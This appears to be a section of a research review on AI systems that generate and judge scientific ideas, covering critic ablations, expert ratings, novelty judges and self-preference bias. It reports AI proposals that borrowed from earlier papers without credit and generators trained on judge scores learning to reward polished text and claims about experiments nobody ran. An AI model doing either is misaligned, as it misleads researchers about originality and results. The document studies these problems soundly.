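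The reviews also seem to be weak guides to correctness. On a set of 600 research ideas, a correct idea got a higher score than an incorrect one 52.1% of the time under the ordinary full review, where guessing would give 50%. Guidance from the meta-review agent raised this to 59.7%. Revision still improved the ideas' quality scores, which came from an automatic evaluation. The best idea averaged 4.7 for direct drafts and 5.6 for evolved ones, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.05 to 1.7 points.

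Elo ratings rose steadily as the co-scientist worked on 203 research goals, but the ranking agent that awards these ratings also guides the search. In a small blind comparison on 11 goals, experts ranked the co-scientist best of four systems, though its average rank of 2.36 was only slightly better than the overall average of 2.5. Laboratory experiments later supported some of its hypotheses, but those results are stronger evidence for the hypotheses than for any particular timing of criticism.

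When Zhao and colleagues removed their critic, the average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.59 out of 5, with similar losses in novelty and feasibility. Five language models gave these ratings, and the 54 researchers in a separate evaluation did not see the version without the critic. The critic scores the same two qualities that the evaluators rated, so part of its benefit may come from steering the generator toward the evaluators' criteria. The loop also uses the critic's scores to choose its next step, so removing them takes away its guidance rather than just delaying the criticism.

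*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss. Its system, InsightAgents, has three expert agents, each with a summary of a different line of research. The experts propose research problems, and a moderator condenses these into three anonymous candidates, which the experts rank independently. Each expert then suggests an approach to the winning problem, and the moderator combines the suggestions into a draft. A separate critic comments only once this draft exists, and it sees the draft and a summary of the discussion but not the full debate. The experts then revise the draft over further rounds.

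In the reduced version, one agent received all three summaries, then chose a problem, wrote a proposal, reviewed it and revised it in a single response. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions on 30 topics. Counting ties as half a win, the reduced version won 19% of comparisons on novelty and 12% on expected effectiveness. It had no separate critic, but it also had fewer agents, fewer rounds and far less computation, and it still criticised its own work. The result is good evidence that the full procedure works better than a quick self-review, but it doesn't show how much the critic contributed.

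The reduced version won 52% of comparisons on feasibility, so the full procedure brought no gain there, even though feasibility was one of the critic's criteria. The AI Scientist's second version also beat InsightAgents on feasibility. Of the judges' explanations that discussed whether a proposal could be carried out, 80% favoured the AI Scientist. The judges cited the scale of the studies InsightAgents proposed, their human annotation and their custom experimental set-ups. A critic who asks for another control or dataset can make a proposal more convincing but harder to carry out. The critic in Ueda and colleagues' experiment was told to avoid human studies and fit the work into two months, so its effect on feasibility might well have been different.

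Evidence from outside the model may help more than another round of reflection. In *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), removing the reflection tool lowered every score, but removing literature search lowered them further, with an overall score of 5.99 compared with 6.43 without reflection. A critic reviewing a proposal on sycophancy is more useful when it cites earlier work that tried the same method than when it raises a general doubt about novelty.

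None of these ablations keeps the same critic and changes only when it comments. A direct test would give the critic the same number of calls in two arrangements. In one, it would comment on every idea as the generator writes it. In the other, it would comment only after the pool was complete, and only on ideas that a judge had selected. Researchers would then compare the best final proposals and the variety across runs.

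In the closest existing comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested selecting one of five separate answers against revising a single answer through two rounds of self-critique. The two methods used a similar number of model calls if each round of self-critique took one call for feedback and one for revision. Selection improved the quality of scientific ideas by about 1 point for both Qwen and Gemma, while self-critique improved it by 3 points for Qwen and more than 6 for Gemma. However, the test put selection at a disadvantage, because the judge was the same small model that had written the answers and it had only five to choose from.

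## Expert ratings of novelty and feasibility before any experiment is run

Language models supplied most of the quality scores in the experiments on agents and critics, so those scores could share the generators' biases. Asking experts to rate proposals avoids this problem and takes far less time than carrying out the projects. But experts often disagree, and which proposals they rate highly depends on the question they are asked.

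### Blind review of human and AI proposals

Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Each received $300 to write one proposal within ten days, and the five best-rated proposals earned another $1,000. Each writer chose one of seven topics. The study paired each human proposal with an AI proposal on the same topic, so neither side could gain by picking more exciting subjects. All the proposals were about prompting language models, because this research is cheap to carry out. The people and the model got the same instructions, the same worked example, and the same template, with sections for an experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan.

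The AI proposals came from Si and colleagues' generate-first pipeline, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of ideas before judging any of them. To choose the judge, the team rewrote conference submissions as proposals and tested several models on them. Given one accepted and one rejected submission, Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time and GPT-4o 61.1%. The first author also made a separate selection from the AI proposals by hand.

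Before the review, a language model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human-written ones kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI proposals from human ones were right half the time. Then 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, spending about half an hour on each. Every proposal had two to four reviewers, none from the writer's institution. The table gives the average score per idea, on scales from 1 to 10.

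| Score | Human proposals | AI proposals, chosen by the model | AI proposals, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways, treating each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation, and corrected for multiple comparisons. Both sets of AI proposals were rated significantly more novel than the human ones in all three tests. With each idea as one observation, the p-value was 0.03 for the proposals the model selected and below 0.01 for those the person selected. The AI proposals were rated slightly less feasible, but the difference was not significant in any test. Judging by the spread of the scores, the proposals the model selected could be anywhere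 from about 0.8 points less feasible to 0.3 points more feasible than the human ones.

The novelty scores were modest in absolute terms. The average AI proposal scored just below 6, where 6 means the idea is probably different enough for a new paper. The human proposals may also have been ordinary, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with their idea during the study, and on average the writers ranked their submission in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

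A generate-first pipeline beat experts on novelty, but the study doesn't show that deferring judgement was the reason, because no version of the pipeline criticised ideas early. The study is better evidence for the value of a good judge. The first author and the model each selected 49 ideas, 17 of which were the same. Since those 17 contribute equally to both averages, the first author's other 32 ideas must have averaged about 0.75 points higher overall than the model's other 32. However, the first author was only one judge and had also helped design the study, so another expert might not do as well.

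### How stable the ratings are

Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting the reviewers of each idea into two halves. They used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half's scores put the same ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On similar measures, reviewers of full papers at two machine-learning conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time.

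The best model judge, Claude comparing ideas in pairs, matched the reviewers' average scores 53.3% of the time. The others ranged from 43.3% for the AI Scientist's reviewer to 51.7% for Claude scoring ideas directly. Si and colleagues conclude that models can't yet evaluate ideas reliably, which seems right, but the test doesn't show that models are much worse than people. It covered half of about 130 different ideas, so the gap between Claude's 53.3% and the human reviewers' 56.1% amounts to about two ideas.

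The drop in Claude's score as a judge, from 71.4% on conference submissions to 53.3% on new ideas, is more worrying. Someone who writes up a finished project knows which version of the method worked, and a proposal derived from the paper may reflect that knowledge. A judge that does well on such proposals may still be close to guessing when the work hasn't been done yet.

Low agreement about individual ideas doesn't undermine the difference in novelty between the groups, because averaging about a hundred reviews per group cancels much of the disagreement. But it does make a few expert ratings per idea more useful for comparing two ways of generating ideas than for picking the best idea.

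An expert's rating of the same idea can also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers at Duke University rated ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI ideas and one human idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The human idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers were not told it would be repeated. Its average overall score rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

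The correlation-like measure of consistency between the rounds was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. The researchers calculated that one person's score for one idea has to change by about 4.4 points before the change is likely to be more than noise. Ratings of originality (0.60) and ease of implementation (0.52) were more consistent than ratings of clarity (0.28). The average barely moved, so the evidence is stronger for inconsistency than for a common shift in standards, although Zhang and colleagues describe the changes as drift.

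Between the rounds, the researchers tuned a model judge to the first set of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first round. The gain became a loss of 0.16 after subtracting the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning brought no lasting improvement. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original gain, and on average nearly half of the AI ideas were the same in both rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the tuning worked, but repeating a known idea in every round is an easy check that other studies could copy.

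### What scientists want to pursue

In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists about hypotheses related to their own work. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and used a model to extract each paper's central question, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models, seven of them trained to reason at length before answering, proposed hypotheses from the question and background alone.

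Each participating author rated five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to pursue them. The 6,749 scientists who took part were about 6% of those invited, and 5,259 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Bao and colleagues found no systematic differences in age, output, citations or earlier work with AI between those who answered and those who didn't.

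Novelty and feasibility had different meanings from those in the study by Si and colleagues. Novelty meant what a hypothesis added to the question and background, and feasibility meant whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test it, with no fixed budget or deadline. The scientists knew that a model had written every hypothesis, and they rated no human-written hypotheses, so the ratings can show which AI hypotheses scientists prefer but not whether AI hypotheses are better than human ones.

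The scientists cared most about probability. With the other ratings held equal, an extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The weight on probability was greatest in biology and medicine, where Bao and colleagues suggest that failed experiments are especially expensive. Scientists with more citations were slightly less willing to pursue AI hypotheses, although they rated these hypotheses no lower.

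In the study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, proposals' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. The fields were different, but the question raters were asked probably matters too. Reviewers who score somebody else's proposal against a conference standard can reward a bold idea and lose nothing if it fails, unlike scientists deciding what to work on themselves. A laboratory that tunes a judge to human ratings should therefore ask raters the question that matches the decision the laboratory has to make.

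*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024) describes SciMuse, a system that uses a network of concepts from 58 million papers to suggest research ideas tailored to a particular scientist. More than 100 research group leaders, from the natural sciences to the humanities, rated how interesting they found over 4,400 of its ideas. Giving the model pairs of concepts chosen with the network did not make the ideas more interesting than giving it only paper titles. This result is a reason for caution about systems such as Deep Ideation, which guides its generator with a keyword network and measured the benefit mainly with model judges.

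### Missing null hypotheses and the spread of ideas

Bao and colleagues also compared how often models and authors propose substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect people might expect is absent. In research on sycophancy, an example would be that a model is no more likely to abandon a correct answer in a longer conversation. Authors proposed at least one such hypothesis in 0.8% of papers, and nearly every model did so in fewer than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed one, no model did. The gap remained when models were given longer extracts from the papers or web search, and in a separate sample of journal articles from 2026.

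The rates clearly differ, but the cause is uncertain. The authors' hypotheses came from finished papers, and some authors may have written theirs after finding no effect. The models' prompt also asked for "publishable" and novel hypotheses, which could discourage predictions of no effect because such results are harder to publish. A designer who wants null hypotheses in the pool could ask for them directly, for example by reserving some calls for them.

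If scientists then choose the most probable and familiar hypotheses, they could narrow the pool further. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in 39 million papers from medicine and the social sciences. The share of abstracts that included a statement of no effect had been rising, but it fell after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The timing fits their concern, but the data do not show which researchers used AI or whether it affected their choice of hypothesis.

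The results on diversity are more encouraging. Reasoning models produced a wider spread of hypotheses than ordinary chat models, and their spread did not differ significantly from the human authors'. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with a standard linear method, the average standard deviation was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for chat models.

This result leaves open whether a reasoning model would avoid the repetition that Si and colleagues found. Bao and colleagues took one response per model for each paper and measured how much the responses varied across papers. A model could give suitably different answers to thousands of different questions and still repeat itself when asked the same question 4,000 times.

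### Automated evaluators and a model trained on the ratings

Bao and colleagues also used the ratings as a large test set for automated evaluators. They gave three models the rubric the scientists used. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. The models rated nearly every idea in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists often gave weak ideas very low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

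Two of the models also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek-R1 gave the AI hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. No scientist rated the human hypotheses, so the gap could be real, but its size differs so much between the two models that neither model's scores are a safe measure of it.

For a harder test, the researchers used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had rated one above the other. Simple novelty measures, such as the share of new word sequences or the distance between embeddings, did little better than guessing. Models that scored each hypothesis separately often did worse than guessing, partly because they gave both hypotheses the same score in many pairs. When the models compared the two hypotheses directly, they agreed with the scientist in 53% to 61% of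 pairs, although their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question.

Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model, which learns to score texts from examples of what people prefer. If the model gives hypotheses A and B the scores a and b, it estimates the probability that a scientist prefers A as

1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' preferences as likely as possible, with an extra term for how strong each preference was. The biology version, built on the open model Qwen3-14B, picked the preferred hypothesis in 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability.

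These percentages are easier to interpret as correlations. If two sets of scores are normally distributed with correlation r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. An accuracy of 69% corresponds to an r of about 0.56, and 62% to about 0.37. By the earlier formula for choosing from a pool, a judge with r = 0.56 gains about 50% more than one with r = 0.37. But these are correlations with one scientist's opinions, and the correlation with a project's true value could be much lower.

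Bao and colleagues report that the reward model exceeds the 61% agreement between independent conference reviewers, but the two results are not directly comparable. The 61% measures agreement between different people about full papers, mostly in computer science, whereas the reward model predicts one scientist's ratings and its prompt includes that scientist's own hypotheses. Its lead over ordinary models is also smaller on some measures than the reported "up to 27%" suggests. For novelty, the version trained on all fields reached 62% to 63%, while the best model that compared pairs directly reached 61%.

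### Whether novelty costs feasibility

A designer who selects ideas for novelty needs to know whether the most novel ones are also the least feasible. Comparing the average ratings of human and AI proposals can't settle this, because AI proposals could be more novel and less feasible on average even if, within each group, the most novel proposals were as feasible as the rest.

In the scores that Si and colleagues collected, AI proposals rated clearly higher on novelty than human ones and perhaps slightly lower on feasibility. Across all the reviews, the correlation between novelty and feasibility was −0.07. Part of this comes from mixing groups with different averages, and correcting for that with the published means and standard deviations leaves about −0.06. With around 300 reviews, a correlation this small can't be distinguished from zero.

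If that figure is right, choosing the most novel of 100 ideas would lower its expected feasibility by only about 0.15 standard deviations. About one idea in sixteen, or about 12 of the 200 distinct ideas on a topic, would be in the top quarter on both scores. A system that needs ideas with both qualities would have a good reason to generate many ideas before choosing among them.

A stronger trade-off between novelty and feasibility could still exist. Reviewers who like a proposal may raise all its scores, which would hide a negative correlation. The study also required every proposal to be a cheap prompting project, which excluded ambitious ideas whose main problem would be feasibility.

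The ratings gathered by Bao and colleagues suggest a weak trade-off between novelty and feasibility in AI hypotheses. A reward model trained only on novelty picked the more feasible hypothesis in 41% to 49% of pairs, depending on the field, which is slightly less often than chance. A model trained only on feasibility was similarly poor at predicting novelty in three fields, but in chemistry it picked the more novel hypothesis in 61% of pairs.

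Familiarity seems to explain some of the trade-off between novelty and feasibility. When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the author's own in cosine similarity, its feasibility rating was about 0.23 points higher and its novelty rating about 0.32 points lower. Scientists may find it easier to imagine an experiment that resembles one they have already run. One reader could therefore find a hypothesis new but difficult while another finds it ordinary but practical. A panel with varied backgrounds would average out some of this effect.

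The other two studies add little on this point. Zhang and colleagues collected originality and implementation scores for each idea but report only that both were positively related to overall quality. The group leaders who used SciMuse rated how interesting they found the ideas, which could reflect novelty, feasibility or neither.

### What can pass for novelty

Good writing can raise a proposal's score without improving the idea. Si and colleagues reduced this risk by making the style uniform, but the AI proposals were still longer, averaging 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones. Despite the extra length, reviewers often complained that the AI proposals were vague about how to carry out the method. For example, one reviewer asked how to calculate the weighted sum required by a step called "Constellation Formation". Vagueness can even raise a novelty score, because reviewers can't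 easily match an unclear method to an existing one.

A proposal may also seem new because the reader doesn't know the relevant work. Reviewers in the same study rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.7 out of 5 on average, and at least one gave a 1. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to existing papers as evidence against a proposal's novelty. But they could still miss relevant papers in half an hour of searching, because the field publishes thousands a year.

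Expected effectiveness is even harder to judge from a written idea. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out human and AI ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

The most serious problem is unrecognised borrowing. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents copied existing work and to look for the sources. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals from Si and colleagues' pipeline, the four AI proposals that team had published as examples, and ten papers by the AI Scientist. For the new proposals, Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic instead of the original study's 4,000. This still left 138 distinct ideas, compared with about 200 in the original study, so most of that study's extra drafts were repetitions.

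The experts gave each document a similarity score from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that a significant part came from two or three papers without credit. They gave 18 of the 50 documents (36%) a 4 or a 5. The source papers' authors confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all documents), and the researchers could not reach the authors for the rest. The confirmed cases included two of the four examples from Si and colleagues and three of the AI Scientist's ten papers. The experts considered only two documents completely original.

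The pipeline's check for copying, in which a model searches for similar papers and compares the proposal with the ten closest, removed only about 1% of proposals. Si and colleagues' reviewers might have missed much of the borrowing too. If 24% of the AI proposals deserved a novelty score of 2 instead of the average 5.6, correcting them would lower the AI average by about 0.9 points, which is more than its lead over the human proposals.

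That calculation assumes that reviewers missed every case and that the human proposals contained no hidden borrowing. Gupta and Pruthi checked no human proposals, so their study can't show that models borrow more than people do. Telling experts to assume copying may also make them too ready to find it, and researchers who wrote the earlier papers have an interest in receiving credit. But the experts probably missed some sources because their time was limited. A laboratory could make its novelty ratings more reliable by having reviewers find the closest existing method and describe the difference before scoring a proposal.

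## Tests of language models as judges of research ideas

Experts have time to review dozens of proposals but not thousands, so a system that generates a large pool usually has a model choose from it. The model's judgment matters more the longer the system defers criticism. In a critique-revision loop, a mistaken objection spoils one draft, and the next round may correct it. If the model judges only at the end, it has to predict which flaws in the unrevised ideas are fatal and which are easy to fix, and its mistakes can permanently eliminate good ideas.

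### Judging novelty

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges of novelty in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, using the public reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A model extracted the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A doctoral student who checked 50 passages agreed with the model on 47. An idea counted as novel if most of its reviewers called it original, none disputed this, and the conference accepted the paper with ratings in the top tenth of its subject area. Low-novelty ideas met the opposite conditions. The judges read abstracts from which a model had removed the results.

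The researchers paired each of 154 novel ideas with a low-novelty human idea ("human pairs") and, separately, with an idea written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ("mixed pairs"). Six models judged which idea in each pair was more novel. Each model voted six times on each pair, three times with the ideas in each order, and the idea with more votes won. The table counts ties as errors. The full instructions defined novelty and warned against rewarding familiar methods strung together.

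| Judge | Human pairs, full instructions | Mixed pairs, full instructions | Mixed pairs, "which was judged novel?" | Mixed pairs, "which is novel?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.2% | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.5% | 86.4% | 100.0% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8% | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8% | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% |
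| GPT-5.4 | 83.1% | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

With the full instructions, accuracy ranged from 74% to 84% on human pairs and from 40% to 86% on mixed pairs. Sonnet 4.5 scored low partly because it judged 35% of the mixed pairs to be ties. It was right on 61% of the rest. The two ideas in each human pair came from opposite ends of the conference's ratings, so a laboratory choosing among its own ideas would usually face closer decisions.

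The judges also gave verdicts on single ideas. The researchers scored these verdicts on a scale where 1 is perfect, giving equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas. Opus 4.6 scored 0.81 on the human ideas and 0.89 on the mixed set, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.67 and 0.71.

A small change in the prompt's wording greatly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on mixed pairs. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. Another simply asked which idea was novel. GPT-5.4 was right on 144 of the 154 mixed pairs (93.5%) with the first prompt and 63 (40.9%) with the second, so its verdict must have changed on at least 81. On human pairs, the same change lowered its accuracy by only 7 points, so testing it on human papers alone would have given little warning of this sensitivity to wording.

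Mentioning reviewers may not have made the judges any better at recognising novelty. It suggests that one abstract comes from a real submission, so a judge could do well by working out which one a person wrote. The gap for GPT-5.4 grew to 68 points when the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan in a uniform format, but an idea's content can also reveal whether a person wrote it. That clue would not help a judge compare ideas that were all written by models.

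Sternlicht and colleagues tested that situation by having the judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model from the same company. Changing the prompt altered 13% to 25% of the GPT judges' verdicts and 26% to 57% of the Claude judges'. Some verdicts would probably have changed even if the same prompt had been run twice, because two such ideas may be about equally novel. GPT-5.4's collapse therefore seems specific to comparisons between human and generated ideas, although no judge's verdicts were fully stable.

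### What the novelty labels can support

The accuracy figures for mixed pairs depend on the assumption that each generated idea is less novel than the human idea beside it. The researchers labelled the pairs this way without checking each one. To make the assumption likely to hold, they used a deliberately simple generator. Sonnet 4.5 received only a subject area and wrote one idea in a single pass, with no access to the literature.

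A computer science professor then judged 30 pairs without knowing who had written each idea, and chose the human idea in all 30. Opus 4.6 had got 25 of these pairs wrong and five right. The 25 included all 21 of its errors on the main set of mixed pairs, and its verdicts on the other 133 pairs in that set agreed with the labels. The professor could have recognised the model's style, but widespread mislabelling looks unlikely. The larger limitation is that a better generator would produce some genuinely novel ideas, and the study can't show how accurately the judges would identify them.

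The instability doesn't depend on this assumption, because a judge that picks idea A under one prompt and idea B under another can't be right both times, whichever idea is more novel. At least 81 verdicts changed even if some labels are wrong, because the researchers compared both sets of verdicts with the same labels.

### More information and more reasoning

Giving the judges abstracts of five related papers raised accuracy on mixed pairs by 16 points for Opus 4.5 and 12 for Sonnet 4.5, but made no significant difference for the other four judges. Reducing the reasoning effort from high to low lowered accuracy by at most 7 points and sometimes raised it. A judge built on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol could search the literature without limit before judging a single idea. It scored 0.78, compared with about 0.89 for Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and cost ten times as much per decision. The cheapest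 simple prompt beat two specialised novelty checkers, including the AI Scientist's, by 8 to 29 points.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which adding the retrieved papers changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. The judge sometimes dismissed a novel idea because different papers covered its separate parts, and sometimes accepted a generated idea because none of the five papers contained all of it. The prompt defined novelty relative to the papers provided, which probably encouraged both mistakes. The warning against strung-together methods was more useful, since removing it lowered every judge's accuracy on mixed pairs by 6 to 21 points.

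A more structured procedure might do better. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2026) describes a system that independently verifies a paper's claims. The system's conclusions about novelty agreed with reviewers' on 75.3% of 182 conference submissions. But this success may not carry over to generated ideas, since *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* reports that model judges consistently rate model-generated research questions as highly novel.

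### Predicting which idea will work

Whether a method works is easier to check than whether it is new, because it can be tested by experiment. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers. They gave models descriptions of both methods, without the results, and asked which had won on more benchmarks. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs.

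Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a similar collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The table compares general-purpose models with judges trained on outcomes.

| Test pairs | General-purpose judge | Judge trained on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
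| Conference papers collected by Wen and colleagues | GPT-4.1: 51% | GPT-4.1: 77% |
| Leaderboards in language processing | GPT-5: 61% | Qwen3-8B: 77% |
| Leaderboards in other fields | GPT-5: 46% | Qwen3-8B, best versions: 46–49% |
| Wen and colleagues' pairs, with the judge trained on leaderboards | GPT-4.1: 51% | Qwen3-8B: 67% |

These scores are harder to achieve than they look, because both teams presented each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right idea both times. A judge that guessed independently each time would score 25%, and one that picked an idea arbitrarily but stuck with it in both orders would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which probably understates their ability. If GPT-4.1 was consistent on 80% of the pairs, for example, a score of 51% would mean that it was right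 on 64% of those.

Training on outcomes clearly helps when the new ideas resemble those in the training data, but in other fields the trained Qwen model was barely better than GPT-5. A laboratory studying sycophancy therefore couldn't assume that a judge trained on translation and question-answering leaderboards would identify good safety experiments.

The comparison with human experts is much smaller. On 45 pairs in language processing, a majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 and the fine-tuned system on 29. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, and it was right on 21 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas won, or most of them lost, a judge could also beat 50% by always picking the new idea or always picking the existing method.

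The researchers checked whether their system relied on superficial clues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to losing ideas didn't mislead it. They also tested 289 features that a model had suggested, such as how mathematical an idea was. The system's accuracy averaged 81% when the feature was stronger in the winning idea and 68.5% when it was not. The system therefore seems to rely partly on such features, some of which may be legitimate evidence.

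### Giving the judge earlier results

Past results can help a judge more than extra reasoning does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how much particular changes, such as a new optimiser or a different mixture of training data, would improve an AI system. Across five settings and 2,653 real experiments, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 when the prompt included other experiments from the same setting. By the formula for choosing from a pool, that rise in correlation would increase the gain by about half.

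Results from other settings also raised the average correlation across five pretraining tasks, from 0.63 to 0.73. On one task, increasing the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.89.

These findings weaken the case for completing and judging the whole pool of ideas before running any experiments. A laboratory could test a few ideas early, show the results to the judge and hide them from the generator. The judge would learn from the experiments, and the generator wouldn't steer later ideas toward the first success. However, Wang and colleagues tested specific changes to existing systems, and a research proposal leaves much more undecided. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) concludes that predictions can already help decide which ideas to run first but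 can't replace the experiments.

### Training judges on preferences

When nobody has run the experiments, a designer can train or test a judge on experts' preferences instead. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 researchers who compared proposals without knowing their source. Fourteen model judges agreed with the experts on overall quality 60% to 73% of the time. They did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Expert preferences are a weak guide to results, so a judge could score higher on this test without getting better at finding projects that work.

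Some developers also train the generator on the judge's scores. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a model trained this way beat its original version in 81.5% of comparisons of the ideas' potential impact, but averaged only 54.2% against three leading models. *TIGER* (2026) warns that this kind of training can reward polished descriptions, repackaged literature and claims about experiments that nobody ran. To counter this, it rewrites ideas in a neutral style and adds separate quality checks.

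A generator trained this way is no longer independent of the judge, even if it never reads any criticism. A different judge that was not used in the training should therefore make the final choice.

### When the critic is the same model as the generator

A designer can give the generator and critic separate prompts and conversations but run both on the same model. The critic then has no earlier answer to defend, but it has the same training as the generator. It might favour text that resembles its own, and it might lack the knowledge to notice the generator's mistakes.

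Language models can favour their own answers when judging, but some early measurements exaggerated this. A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't solve the problem. To allow for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, compared judges' votes on their own answers with their votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, although these accounted for about 90% of the total measured effect.

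Style seems to explain part of the rest. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so the text showed no model's writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges weren't told who had chosen each set. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had chosen it.

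Hiding the author's name may not be enough if the style remains. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model ranked its own medical answers more favourably than outside judges did, even without knowing the source. Revealing the source slightly reduced the effect, which conflicts with the result for story constraints. Rewriting all the proposals in a uniform style, as well as anonymising them, is therefore a sensible precaution.

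In research tasks, the measured self-favouritism is small. The judges in *Re-Search* (2026), which studies ideation through a questioning game, rated their own model family 0.17 to 0.33 points higher than the other judges did. By comparison, one judge was about 1.2 points more lenient than the others toward all models. Leaving out same-family judges didn't change the ranking of the models. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* found no sign that models were more optimistic when predicting the results of their own machine-learning ideas than those of others (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.06 to 0.08).

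Apparent favouritism can also depend on the prompt. In the study by Sternlicht and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 compared its own ideas with Opus 4.5's. Under the full instructions, it preferred Opus's ideas in 38% of pairs, while the other five judges did so in 59% to 66%. When the prompt mentioned reviewers, Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus's ideas in 67% of pairs. Ties partly explain the 38% figure, but testing only one prompt would still have been misleading about how much Sonnet 4.5 favours its own ideas.

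Favouritism is most likely to change the ranking when the pool mixes several models' ideas or includes human ones. It could also matter in a revision loop, when the judge compares an original idea with its own model's revision. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites earlier evidence that repeated self-revision makes text more fluent and strengthens a model's preference for it.

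Shared ignorance is probably a more serious problem than favouritism. A generator tends to propose ideas that its training makes plausible, and a critic with the same training will find many of them plausible too. A model that has never encountered a paper on training assistants to disagree politely may propose the method as a new remedy for sycophancy and then, as critic, approve it as new. The studies of favouritism measure scores and preferences, so they don't show how many such mistakes a same-model critic misses.

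Using a critic from another company helps only to the extent that its knowledge and errors differ from those of the model that generated the ideas. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them, so a critic from another company isn't necessarily independent. Records of past experiments or a specialist's knowledge may provide more independence.

### Using an unreliable judge

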